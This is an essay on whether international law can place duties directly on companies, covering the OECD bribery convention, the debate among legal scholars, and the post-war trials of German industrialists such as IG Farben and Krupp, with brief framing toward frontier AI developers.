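# Binding Corporations Directly under International Law, and Whether It Could Work for Frontier AI

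## How international law reaches companies

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It also covers international organisations, some conduct of individuals and, much less certainly, companies. It usually reaches a company only through a government. States agree on a rule, and each then passes a law that its companies must obey. Since 1945, courts, governments and UN bodies have tried several times to place duties on companies directly. These attempts are now relevant to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

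### Where the rules come from

Lawyers usually take their list of the sources of international law from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, and uses earlier judgments and scholars' writings to help work out what the rules are.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a United Nations text of 1969, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state that signs a treaty is normally not bound by it until it ratifies it, which means formally declaring its consent to the other states, often after a vote in its parliament. Ratification can also determine when a treaty takes effect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, produced the *Convention on Combating Bribery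 of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* in 1997. Under its main rule on entry into force, the Convention could take effect only once five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, and those five had to account for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. The threshold served an aim the preamble describes as essential, equivalence between the parties' measures, because few governments would want to punish their own exporters for bribes while foreign rivals went on paying them. The Convention took effect in February 1999, and any party can leave it on a year's notice.

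Customary international law consists of unwritten rules, which form without a specific moment of consent when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. According to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, neither a widespread practice that nobody regards as obligatory nor a shared conviction that nobody acts on is enough to create a rule. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Once a rule exists, it binds every state except one that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The *Draft conclusions* are non-binding guidance, which the UN General Assembly "took note" of in December 2018, according to the Commission's *Identification of customary international law*.

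Companies do not make customary international law. The Commission's commentary lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct is "neither creative nor expressive" of it. Even if every AI developer spent decades testing its models in the same way before release, a customary rule could arise only if states adopted the practice, or reacted to it, in the belief that the law required it.

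Soft law consists of agreed international standards that are not legally binding. The OECD has produced both binding and non-binding texts on bribery. In its Anti-Bribery Convention, the articles on the offence and on the liability of companies both begin "Each Party shall", while its *Recommendation for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* only "recommends" that countries take effective measures. Governments that adopt a recommendation make a political commitment to do their best, and no one can sue them for failing. States have been more willing to address companies in soft law than in treaties, perhaps because soft law has so few legal consequences. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are an example.

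Binding international rules are usually addressed to states because states make them and because the procedures for settling disputes are designed for states. States automatically have international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights or owe duties under international law, while international organisations have it because states gave it to them. Only states may be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and even they must have consented to its jurisdiction. In its guide for the public, the Court tells companies that it cannot deal with their applications. A state may bring the complaint of a company that has its nationality against another state as its own, but no equivalent procedure exists for bringing a company before the Court as a defendant.

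### Indirect and direct duties

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention places its duties on states. Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime to offer or give a foreign official an undue advantage in order to win or keep business. Article 2 requires each party to make legal persons liable as well. A legal person is an entity other than a human being, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A company's own duty not to bribe begins when a national parliament enacts the ban. This is an indirect corporate duty, meaning a duty that a company owes under national law because a treaty requires the state to impose it.

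The same ban could also be worded this way: "No company shall give a foreign public official an undue advantage in order to obtain business." (This wording is invented, and the Convention has no such article.) If states put that sentence in a treaty and meant it to apply as written, they would create a direct corporate duty, meaning one that international law itself places on a company, whether or not national law repeats it.

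The two forms have different results when a state ratifies the Convention but never passes the law it requires. The state is then in breach, but a company based there that pays a bribe abroad has broken no law of its own country and no rule of international law. Under the invented article, the company would be in breach from the day it paid. The distinction concerns where the duty comes from and leaves open who enforces it. A national court might well apply a direct duty if its country's constitution allowed.

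A practical advantage of indirect duties is that each country can fit them to its own legal system. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) call for "functional equivalence" between national measures rather than uniformity. For instance, a state whose legal system does not recognise that a company can commit a crime need not change that principle, provided it imposes other effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, including fines. The drawback is that a company's exposure depends on which country's law applies to it.

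International law still normally reaches companies through states, even for problems that companies largely cause. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The legal scholar Harro van Asselt explains in *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* (2025) that the judges found that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. They did not suggest that companies have climate obligations of their own. Three weeks earlier the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further and stated that corporations have "obligations and responsibilities" on climate, but the concrete steps it listed, such as laws requiring companies to disclose emissions, were also for states to take.

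Legal arguments about AI have also tended to place obligations on states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this obligation on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay where the harm could be irreversible. The paper treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, while acknowledging that lawyers still dispute its exact content. Even if the paper is right on every point, the obligation falls on governments and would affect an AI developer only when a government legislated.

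### Why large companies strain the system

Relying on each state to control its own companies works best when a company operates in only one state. A transnational corporation is a group of companies under common control that operates in more than one country. Its home state is where it is based, and its host states are the other countries where it operates. In his 2008 report *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, John Ruggie, then the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, traced corporate abuses to "governance gaps" between the reach of such groups and the capacity of societies to manage the harm they do.

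A hypothetical mining group has its parent company in a rich country and a wholly owned subsidiary in a poor one. The subsidiary poisons a river. The villagers downstream can sue the subsidiary, but it may own little besides the mine. The parent has the money, but it is a separate legal person. As a shareholder, it can lose what it invested, but limited liability means it doesn't have to pay the subsidiary's debts, even though it owns every share. According to Ruggie, a parent is generally liable for its subsidiary's wrongs only if it controls operations so closely that the subsidiary is merely its agent. The link would be weaker still if the group bought its ore from an independent supplier, even one that sold to nobody else.

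International human rights law obliges the host state to protect people in its territory from abuse by companies. Ruggie found that some states, particularly developing ones, lack the inspectors and courts to enforce their own laws against a transnational group. Others hold back because they are competing for investment. He surveyed the worst allegations against companies and found that they came disproportionately from low-income countries, countries in or just out of conflict, and places with weak courts and heavy corruption.

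That leaves the home state, which is often able to regulate its companies' conduct abroad but unwilling to do so. Ruggie reported that experts disagree on whether international law requires a home state to prevent abuses by its companies abroad. There is more agreement that international law allows it to, provided that it has a recognised ground of jurisdiction, such as the company's nationality, and acts reasonably towards the other state. Governments still hesitate because they are unsure how far their laws may reach and worry that their companies will lose business or move their headquarters.

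A recent example comes from the United States, whose Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had banned the bribery of foreign officials since 1977, twenty years before the Convention. On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that paused most new enforcement under the Act for 180 days, according to the law firm Bradley (2025). The White House said the order was meant to restore American competitiveness and security (*President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement*, 2025). New enforcement guidelines followed in June. A year after the order, Nephew (2026) judged in *A Year Later* that the pause, staffing cuts and reversals of sanctions had together weakened American enforcement against corruption.

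Enforcement did not stop altogether. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager of BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance firm owned by Lufthansa, pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026 to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. BizJet itself had agreed to pay an $11.8 million criminal penalty in 2012. But prosecutors had announced the charges against the manager in 2013, so his plea is weak evidence of their willingness to bring new cases.

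### Four questions to ask of any route

A rule can mention companies, or even address them, and still change nothing for them. To judge a rule's effect, it helps to ask whom it binds, what they must do, which body can find a breach, and what follows from one.

The bribery Convention involves two layers of duty. At the international level, it binds states, of which there are 46 according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They must criminalise foreign bribery, make companies liable for it and punish it effectively. The OECD Working Group on Bribery, made up of the parties and Ukraine, which is in the process of joining the Convention, monitors their compliance. Each country answers a questionnaire about its own performance, and the group then examines each country in turn.

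A poor review has mild consequences. In March 2025 the OECD Working Group on Bribery adopted a report on Belgium. Belga News Agency reported that no Belgian company had faced a sanction for foreign bribery since the previous review in 2013, and that courts had convicted only five individuals. The group's *Public Summary Record* (2025) lists the response: recommendations, a press release and an invitation to report back in writing in March 2027.

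The American pause is a harder test of the third question. Article 5 of the Convention forbids parties to let considerations of national economic interest influence the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery, which is hard to reconcile with an order that cites competitiveness. An American lawyer could reply that the same article leaves prosecution to each party's own rules. The commentaries accept prosecutorial discretion, but they require prosecutors to exercise it on professional grounds, free of improper political influence. I think the better reading is that the order conflicts with Article 5.

 

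But nobody has the authority to settle the point, because the Convention has no clause referring disputes to a court and the Working Group can only report and recommend.

The answers are firmer at the national level. National law forbids companies to bribe, prosecutors and courts can find a breach, and a fine may follow. The commentaries mention other possible sanctions, including exclusion from public contracts and court-ordered winding up. The OECD Working Group on Bribery recorded that, by the end of 2020, 25 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 684 people and 245 companies or other legal persons in criminal proceedings. That is about eleven legal persons a year across the whole membership. Enforcement has been real but uneven, since many parties had contributed nothing to these totals.

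The invented article that begins "No company shall" answers only the first two questions, by binding companies and prohibiting bribery. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against a company that broke this rule. States would have to set up a new tribunal or open their own courts to such claims, and they would also have to set and collect the penalties. A direct duty would bind companies even where a state has failed to legislate, but enforcement would still depend on states.

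Scholars dispute whether a company can owe duties under international law at all. That dispute comes next, followed by five routes through which international law might reach companies: criminal trials, civil suits, UN standards, the draft UN treaty on business and human rights, and investment treaties. The final question is which of these, if any, could bind a frontier AI developer.

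## Can a company owe duties under international law?

International lawyers mostly agree that states could place duties on companies directly, but they disagree about whether states have already done so and whether it would help. The discussion usually starts with two old advisory opinions, neither of which concerned a company.

### The Danzig and Reparation opinions

After the First World War, Danzig became a Free City under the protection of the League of Nations, and Poland took over its railways. A 1921 agreement between the two governments set the terms for Danzig's railway officials to enter Polish service. Danzig argued that the officials could bring money claims against the Polish Railways Administration in Danzig's courts directly under the agreement. Poland replied that an international agreement creates rights and obligations only between its parties, that Poland had never incorporated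 this one into its legislation, and that it was responsible only to Danzig for any breach.

In *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted Poland's general rule that an international agreement does not, as such, create rights and obligations for private individuals. But it held that the parties may intend an agreement to do exactly that, by adopting definite rules for individuals that national courts can enforce. The Court looked for that intention in the agreement's terms and in how the parties had applied it. One clause let Poland introduce disciplinary laws that departed from the agreement, but the agreement's provisions then had to be changed to match. That change would have been pointless if, as Poland argued, Polish law alone governed the officials. The Court concluded that the officials could sue on the agreement.

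This is fairly weak support for corporate duties, because the officials were claiming rights against a public body and the Court did not need the word "obligations" to decide the point. In *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors*, Matos (2026) draws from the opinion the rule that a court should presume states do not mean to bind private parties unless they make that intention clear.

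The other opinion followed the 1948 murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its agents. In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) the Court answered that it could. The judges reasoned that the subjects of a legal system need not be identical in nature or in the extent of their rights, and that the UN could be an international legal person without being a state or having all of a state's rights and duties. By the same logic, a company could owe one duty under international law without owing everything that states owe. The analogy is limited because states founded the UN by treaty and gave it its tasks, which they do not do for a mining company.

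The argument is that states make international law and can address a rule to private persons if they make that intention plain. A private person does not have to resemble a state to be bound by such a rule. So if companies are no different from other private persons in this respect, states can create duties for companies whenever they choose.

The last premise needs evidence from outside the two opinions, and the law of war provides some. Individuals have been held responsible for international crimes since the Nuremberg trials. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, binds "each Party to the conflict", and Matos notes that international courts have interpreted those words to include rebel groups. Rebel groups are the more useful precedent because, like companies, they are organisations, and they often have no legal status in national law.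 If international law can bind them, it can presumably bind a registered company, which does have that status.

Some lawyers have objected that companies lack international legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights or duties under international law. Matos points out that because personality is only this capacity, using it to explain where a duty comes from is circular. The objection has also lost most of its supporters. Ratner (2001), in *Corporations and Human Rights*, argued for corporate duties and found "no theoretical bar" to them. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, argued for caution but also found "no conceptual obstacle."

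### Has a treaty already done it?

It does not follow that any treaty now binds companies. To sort real examples from apparent ones, Matos borrows three tests from the legal scholar Markos Karavias. First, the duty must arise under international law and apply to the company's own conduct. Second, a breach must make the company responsible under international law, with further obligations such as paying reparation. Third, a court must be able to enforce the duty by applying international law, though no such court need exist yet. The second test is needed because, as Anne Peters explains in *Beyond Human Rights* (2016), compliance is a matter of goodwill if no responsibility follows from a breach.

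Most treaties that deal with companies, including the bribery Convention, place duties on states rather than on the companies themselves. Andrew Clapham, a leading advocate of human rights duties for private actors, discussed several treaties of this kind as creating international crimes for legal persons, but Vázquez objects that they only require states to impose the penalties. Likewise, the UN convention on racial discrimination covers discrimination by "any persons, group, or organization", but the duty to end it falls on governments.

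European Union law is the clearest example of direct duties. The EU's founding treaty forbids companies to restrict competition, and one company can enforce that ban against another in court. In 1976 the European Court of Justice applied the treaty's rule on equal pay for men and women against the Belgian airline Sabena. Ratner treats EU law as a category of international law, as the European Court did in the 1960s, and concludes that states can bind companies by treaty whenever they have the political will. But the EU has its own legislature and courts, and some observers think it now resembles a federation more than a treaty. Its success may therefore be weak evidence of what 190 states could agree on at the UN.

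The 1969 convention on oil pollution is a harder case. Under its main rule, which does not mention states, a ship's owner "shall be liable for any pollution damage" caused by the ship's oil. Ratner reads this as international law placing a duty on the shipowner and leaving national courts to enforce it. Vázquez reads similar words in the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on airline liability, as an instruction to states to have their courts decide claims by the treaty's rules.

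Suppose a tanker spills oil off the coast of a state that ratified the 1969 oil convention but never passed a law to give effect to it. If treaties there do not affect private parties until parliament acts, as in the United Kingdom, local fishermen could not sue under the convention. On Ratner's reading, the shipowner still owes them compensation under international law, while on Vázquez's only the state has broken its obligations. Ratner rightly notes that national courts also try war criminals without making war crimes purely national offences. That shows a direct duty can coexist with national enforcement, but not that the oil convention creates one. Vázquez's reading seems safer, especially since an owner can be liable under such a treaty without having done anything unlawful.

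The UN Security Council can also address private parties. In 2014 it demanded that "all foreign terrorist fighters disarm", and Matos argues that such demands can bind because the Council acts on behalf of the UN's member states. It has been more hesitant with companies. Under the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, oil companies had to apply to a Council committee for permission to trade and then follow the committee's directions. But in 2000, when the Council wanted to stop diamond sales from funding the war in Sierra Leone, it only encouraged the diamond manufacturers' association to cooperate. Ratner presumes that the Council's members doubted they could do more.

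### Has custom already done it?

The claim that customary international law already binds companies is strongest for a few grave wrongs. Vázquez counts war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour among the rules that apply directly to private individuals. It is less clear whether a company that commits them is itself responsible, alongside its managers. James Crawford and Christopher Greenwood, who both later became judges of the International Court of Justice, gave expert declarations against corporate responsibility in an American lawsuit over the oil company Talisman's conduct in Sudan.

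National courts have not settled whether a company can owe duties under international law. In *Nevsun* (2020), the Canadian Supreme Court let a claim proceed because customary international law might bind a mining company, but, as Matos complains, it never asked how such a duty would arise. The United States Supreme Court left the general question open in *Kiobel* (2013) and *Jesner* (2018).

The evidence that companies owe duties is even weaker outside the grave crimes. Advocates often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose preamble is addressed to "every individual and every organ of society". The American scholar Louis Henkin concluded that these words cover every company. Vázquez answers that the preamble calls on individuals and organs of society to promote human rights by teaching, education and "progressive measures", which does not make them liable for violations.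 The Declaration was not binding when the General Assembly adopted it. Many of its rights have probably become customary law since, but even supporters of corporate duties concede that this passage of the preamble has not.

Two international courts had a chance to say more about companies' duties in their climate opinions of July 2025. According to van Asselt, some participants argued before the International Court of Justice that a state is not generally responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied that the emissions need not be attributed to the state, because the wrong is the state's own failure to regulate. It said states must make rules for private operators, monitor them and enforce the rules effectively. It did not say how strict those rules should be or whether they should cover companies' operations abroad.

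The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further on both points. It told states to require companies to find and address climate harm throughout their value chains, including emissions abroad. It also said that companies have climate obligations of their own, which is the closest either court came to recognizing a direct corporate duty, but van Asselt reports that the Court took this wording from a UN working group. The Court added that some companies, such as fossil fuel producers, bear greater responsibility than others, and concluded that states must supervise them more closely. The opinion described no consequence in international law for a company that fell short, so the statement about companies' own obligations would probably not meet Karavias's second test. It is better evidence of how some judges want the law to develop than of a custom that states already accept.

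### Objections to direct duties

A treaty binds a state because the state consents to it, and companies do not consent to treaties. Antonio Cassese tried to solve a similar problem for rebel groups with a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty can bind an outside state that accepts the obligation in writing. Matos thinks private parties' consent is unnecessary, because the rule protects the independence and equality of states, a status companies lack. A person can likewise be tried for genocide without having agreed to the law against it. On his account, states have the power to impose duties on private parties, even those with no link to them by nationality or territory, provided the duties are addressed to those parties.

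That answers the objection for companies, but other states can still object. Matos accepts that states must respect one another's authority to regulate at home. If twenty states agreed on a rule for every mining company in the world, a state outside the agreement could complain that they had intruded on its right to govern mines in its own territory. The twenty would need its consent, or at least would have a much stronger case with it.

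States can impose duties on companies without granting them further rights. This addresses another worry, that companies will gain power as well as burdens if lawyers recognise them as subjects of international law. Companies also already have many of the benefits. Investment treaties let them take governments to arbitration, and the European Court of Human Rights has upheld a newspaper's right to free speech. Jonathan Charney, whom Ratner cites, observed that companies' uncertain status lets them "have it both ways", with rights and no duties.

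The worry is stronger when applied to how states would write the rules. Ratner wants businesses directly involved in working them out. Matos would deny companies any formal part in making law, because they exist to pursue particular interests and have no way to weigh the public's. But he too recommends that states consult them, and a large company can have considerable influence through consultation even without a vote.

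Direct duties might also give governments an excuse. The American law professor Kenneth Anderson argued, in a declaration for the litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, that they would dilute responsibility and morally excuse states. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, a 2004 conference paper, gives the usual reply that companies' obligations would supplement those of states, not replace them. Vázquez adds that if corporate duties eased the burden on governments, governments would welcome them. Yet they had just declined to adopt a set of UN Norms that contemplated such duties.

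Vázquez thinks governments resist direct duties on companies because they would lose control. At present, a state that finds a treaty inconvenient can decline to enforce it, and its companies face no penalty as long as they follow each country's law. If an international body could punish companies directly, states could no longer shield them. He compares the change to the American move from the Articles of Confederation, which let the central government give orders only to the states, to the Constitution, which let it legislate for individuals.

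This leads to a dilemma, which I take to be the most serious difficulty for supporters of direct duties. 

States will probably refuse to create international legal duties for companies if those duties come with effective enforcement, but without it companies will probably ignore them. States often keep their treaties without coercion because they fear retaliation, want others to trust their promises and benefit from the system as a whole. Vázquez doubts that these motives would work as well on companies, which are far more numerous and never agreed to the rules.

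Ratner had anticipated part of this, arguing that even a duty no court enforces gives campaigners and international organisations a standard to hold companies to, and that states built up human rights law although many of them were reluctant to obey it. That is a reasonable case for trying, but Vázquez's prediction about what states would agree to has held up better so far. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights, which governments began negotiating nine years after his essay, is addressed only to states, as Matos notes.

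Human rights duties are also hard to move from states to companies because they were written for governments. A company can't grant asylum or guarantee a speedy trial. Economic and social rights raise a different problem, because the UN covenant on them requires each state to work towards them "to the maximum of its available resources". Vázquez asks what that could mean for a company. Must it pay the highest wages it can afford, and if so, who decides how much profit it may keep?

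Ratner agrees that the list can't simply be applied to companies. Like Clapham, he starts from the idea that human rights protect human dignity, which private parties can also injure. He then derives a company's duties from four things: its ties to the government, its connection with the people affected, the right in question and the company's structure. These duties are narrower than a state's but not trivial. For example, a company cannot provide a fair trial, but it can help make one unfair by giving prosecutors a forged document about a union organiser. In a 2005 essay, Philip Alston criticised the term "non-state actor", likening it to a small child's habit of calling every other animal "not-a-cat". The term covers oil companies, churches and rebel armies, so it gives no indication of which duties would suit any of them.

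The remaining objection is that international law has no rules of responsibility for companies. For states, the International Law Commission has worked out whose acts count as the state's and what excuses a breach. For individuals, criminal law has rules on complicity, duress and superior orders. Vázquez, despite his doubts about direct duties, thinks the gap for companies is easy to fill because companies act through people, and ordinary principles of agency can attribute those people's acts to the company. This works well enough when the manager of a single company orders a crime, but less well for a transnational group, where someone must decide whether a parent company is responsible for the acts of its subsidiary or supplier. States could write such rules into a treaty, but a court that relied on custom would have to invent many of them.

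### A company that runs a prison

Suppose a state hires a company to run a prison, and one of the company's guards beats a prisoner so badly that it amounts to torture. The company holds powers that normally belong to a government, so the case that it owes a duty directly under international law should be about as strong as it can be.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of any body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary gives private prison guards as an example. The state therefore cannot escape its duties by hiring a contractor. The rule makes the state responsible for the beating, but it does not settle whether the company has also broken international law. Vázquez says that attribution in general applies the traditional model and is not an exception to it.

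The guard may be prosecuted. The UN Convention against Torture requires states to make torture a crime, and it covers pain inflicted by a person "acting in an official capacity", which can include a private guard with public powers. The convention does not itself impose a duty on the company. Customary international law adds little. The beating could be a crime against humanity if it formed part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but a single beating would not normally qualify, and whether companies can commit such crimes is disputed.

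States could change this with one sentence in a treaty that forbids any company holding prisoners to torture or degrade them. Human rights duties would then be largely straightforward to transfer, because the company controls the prisoner's food, medical care and discipline. The company still couldn't sensibly be held to the right to a speedy trial, because the courts control that.

The new duty might add little in a country with working courts, because the prisoner could probably sue the company for assault under national law. It would matter more where the government that hired the company blocks lawsuits against the company, provided the prisoner could reach a court that the government didn't control and that had jurisdiction over the claim.

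## The trials of German industrialists and the exclusion of companies from the International Criminal Court

After the Second World War, Allied courts tried the owners and managers of several German companies for war crimes, but did not try the companies. In 1998 the states that founded the International Criminal Court considered giving it power over companies as well as people, and decided not to. Lawyers who doubt that international criminal law applies to companies rely heavily on both events, although the post-war judgments are more ambiguous than these lawyers tend to admit.

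### Who stood trial

The four main Allies set up the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg to try the Nazi leadership. They charged one industrialist there, Gustav Krupp of the Krupp arms firm, but he was unfit to plead, according to Hansard (1952), the record of the British Parliament. Individual occupying powers tried other industrialists in their own courts.

The Allied Control Council, through which the four powers governed Germany, gave those courts a common legal basis in its Law No. 10 of 20 December 1945. The law covered crimes against peace (chiefly waging aggressive war), war crimes, crimes against humanity and membership of organisations that the International Military Tribunal had declared criminal. A court could impose penalties from loss of civil rights to death, and could order a defendant to forfeit property. The Americans held twelve trials under Law No. 10 at Nuremberg,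 including three of industrialists. British military courts worked under a Royal Warrant of 1945 and applied the older laws and usages of war.

| Case | Court | Defendants | Main charges | Convicted | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B | British, Hamburg, 1946 | 3 | Supplying gas to kill interned civilians | 2 | Death |
| Flick | American, Nuremberg, 1947 | 6 | Slave labour, plunder | 3 | 2½ to 7 years |
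| IG Farben | American, Nuremberg, 1947–48 | 23 | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour | 13 | 1½ to 8 years |
| Krupp | American, Nuremberg, 1947–48 | 12 | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour | 11 | Nearly 3 to 12 years |

The Zyklon B case was the simplest. Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, of the firm Tesch & Stabenow, had arranged the supply of poison gas to Auschwitz. The court convicted them because they knew the camp would use it to kill inmates, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). It acquitted their colleague Joachim Drosihn. Tesch and Weinbacher were executed on 16 May 1946, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*. The Farben tribunal later heard a similar charge about gas and acquitted all the defendants of it, finding the evidence insufficient.

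Prosecutors charged 24 Farben officials, but one was too ill to stand trial. The Farben and Krupp tribunals acquitted all their defendants of crimes against peace and of conspiracy, so the convictions in those two cases were for plunder and slave labour.

### Plunder

The law on plunder came from the Hague Regulations of 1907, which allow an occupying army to requisition goods for its own needs but forbid it to pillage or confiscate private property. Krupp's lawyers objected that the Regulations mention the occupying state but never a private person. If that was right, a businessman could not violate the Regulations.

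All three American tribunals rejected this argument. The Krupp judges held that the laws of war bind private individuals as much as officials and soldiers, although the degree of guilt may differ. The prosecutors in the Flick case cited a precedent from just after the First World War, when a French military court convicted the steelmaker Hermann Röchling and several others of plundering French property. An appeal court later annulled that judgment on technical grounds.

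The Farben tribunal mainly asked whether the owner had parted with the property freely. Farben had gained control of much of the French dye industry through a contract called the Francolor agreement. The judges held that a fair price would have been no defence, because the company had used the power of the German occupation to force the French to agree. They did not find plunder in Farben's dealings with another French firm, Rhône-Poulenc, because they found no threat of seizure. In all, they convicted nine men of plunder.

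Friedrich Flick's conviction for plunder shows how strict the rule could be. The tribunal found him guilty because he ran the Rombach steel plant in occupied France without its owner's consent, even though he had not expelled the owner and he left the plant in better condition than he found it.

The rule was also narrow because it depended on a war. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Nazi officials pressed an Austrian bank to sell the Berndorfer metal works to Krupp, which paid less than a third of what it thought the works were worth. The majority of the Krupp tribunal found it had no jurisdiction over the purchase. Judge William Wilkins dissented, comparing the deal to a bank robbery in which the robber had an army instead of a pistol. He thought it absurd that an invader should escape the rules just because no one resisted.

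### Slave labour and the defence of necessity

The American tribunals all treated the forced employment of foreign civilians and concentration camp inmates as criminal. Prosecutors alleged that Krupp had used more than 55,000 foreign workers, 18,000 prisoners of war and 5,000 camp inmates over about five years. The defendants mainly argued necessity. They said the government had set production quotas, had supplied forced labourers because no one else was available, and would have punished any manager who refused to take them.

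The Flick tribunal accepted this defence for four of its six defendants. It found that state labour offices allocated the workers, that no plant could effectively object, and that the secret police were ready to punish obstruction savagely. One of the four, Otto Steinbrinck, was still sentenced to five years in prison on other charges. The tribunal rejected the defence for Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because they had gone further than the government required. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota for railway freight cars and then helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them.

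The Farben judges asked whether a defendant had any real moral choice. They held that a man could not plead necessity if he had acted on his own initiative or gone beyond his orders, and so convicted five men for slave labour. The longest sentences went to Otto Ambros and Walter Dürrfeld, two of the five, who were responsible for Farben's plant at Auschwitz. Judge Paul Hebert dissented because he thought Farben had cooperated willingly to keep up production. He would have convicted twenty defendants for slave labour, all except the three he identified as not being members of the managing board.

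The necessity defence failed completely at the Krupp trial. The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of using forced labour and acquitted the twelfth for lack of evidence against him. The judges held that necessity requires a threat that actually overpowers a person's will. They found that the firm had an "ardent desire to employ forced labour", so its managers had wanted what the government wanted. They also held that the harm a defendant avoids must be serious enough to justify the harm he does. If the defendants had refused, the worst result would probably have been that Alfried Krupp, Gustav's son, lost his plant and the others lost their jobs.

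The Flick and Krupp tribunals differed mainly over the facts. Both took their definition of necessity from the same American textbook, and both denied the defence to men who had sought out forced labour. The Krupp judges noted that most of the Flick defendants had not wanted forced labour. They also saw less danger in refusing it than the Flick judges had. Managers in the two firms may not have faced such different risks, since both firms operated under the same dictatorship.

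### Did IG Farben itself break international law?

Farben was among the largest companies in Germany. United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948) gives its 1942 workforce as 187,700 and describes holdings in about 900 other firms. The prosecution called it "a state within a state" but did not charge the company.

The judges nevertheless wrote about the company as a wrongdoer. In the part of the judgment reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, they found that offences against property "were committed by Farben" and that its actions violated the Hague Regulations. When they later turned to the defendants, they explained that the company was not before them and could not receive criminal penalties "in these proceedings". They wrote that they had used its name to describe the "instrumentality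 of cohesion" in whose name the plunder took place.

The tribunals required proof that each man had taken part in a crime, or had known of it and approved. Membership of the managing board was not enough. A director who had ordered or assisted a crime was liable even if he had acted through the company.

Lawyers have since disagreed about what these passages mean for companies. Some read "Farben" as shorthand for the people who worked there, which would mean the tribunal found no crime by a company. In *Jesner*, the 2018 American case, Justice Anthony Kennedy took the Nuremberg trials as evidence against corporate liability because the tribunals had tried only people. Others answer that the judges could not have punished a company that nobody had charged, and that the judges were making only this point when they remarked on penalties.

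The tribunal's statement of the law is good evidence for the second view. The judges wrote that "private individuals, including juristic persons" violate international law when they exploit an occupation to take property against the owner's will. "Juristic person" means legal person, so the judges were stating a rule that covers companies, not just using Farben's name loosely. However, the company had no chance to defend itself, and the tribunal attached no consequence to its breach. The judgment is therefore reasonable support for a direct corporate duty not to plunder, but weak support for the claim that a company can be guilty of an international crime.

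### The seizure and break-up of the company

The Allies had already dealt with Farben by other means before the trial began. In July 1945 the US Military Government seized its property in the American zone, with the company's "destruction" as a stated aim. On 30 November 1945, three weeks before Law No. 10, the Control Council's Law No. 9 transferred ownership of Farben's assets in Germany to the Council and put them under a committee of four officers, one for each occupying power. The committee was to hand over some plants as reparations, destroy those used only for war, spread the ownership of the rest, end Farben's cartels and control its research and production.

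Advocates of corporate liability see the seizure of Farben's property as punishment. The law singled out one company because, according to the law, it had "knowingly" helped to build up Germany's capacity for war. Losing everything it owned in Germany was worse than any fine. The seizure may also be a practical reason why the prosecutors did not charge Farben in 1947, since there was little left to take.

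The case against that reading seems stronger. No court had tried Farben. The Council wanted to stop Germany from threatening its neighbours again, and controls on research served that purpose whether or not the company had committed a crime. It cited preparation for war as its reason, while the tribunal later based its convictions on plunder and slave labour. The Council was also acting as the government of Germany, and governments often nationalise or break up companies without accusing them of crimes. The episode shows that states acting together can destroy a large company, but not that international law made the company criminally liable.

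Krupp's business came closer to receiving a criminal penalty. In December 1943, a decree by Hitler had turned the Krupp corporation into an unincorporated family firm owned by Alfried Krupp, so when the tribunal ordered him to forfeit all his property, the order covered the business. The same penalty could not have worked against Farben, which belonged to about half a million shareholders. The presiding judge, H. C. Anderson, dissented from the forfeiture.

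### The early releases

Few of the industrialists served their full sentences. In January 1951 John J. McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, reviewed the cases of the 89 people convicted by the Nuremberg tribunals who were still in Landsberg prison. He reduced 78 of their sentences, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and “American Justice”*. Alfried Krupp and eight of his co-defendants qualified for immediate release. Krupp had served just under six years of his twelve-year sentence, counting from April 1945.

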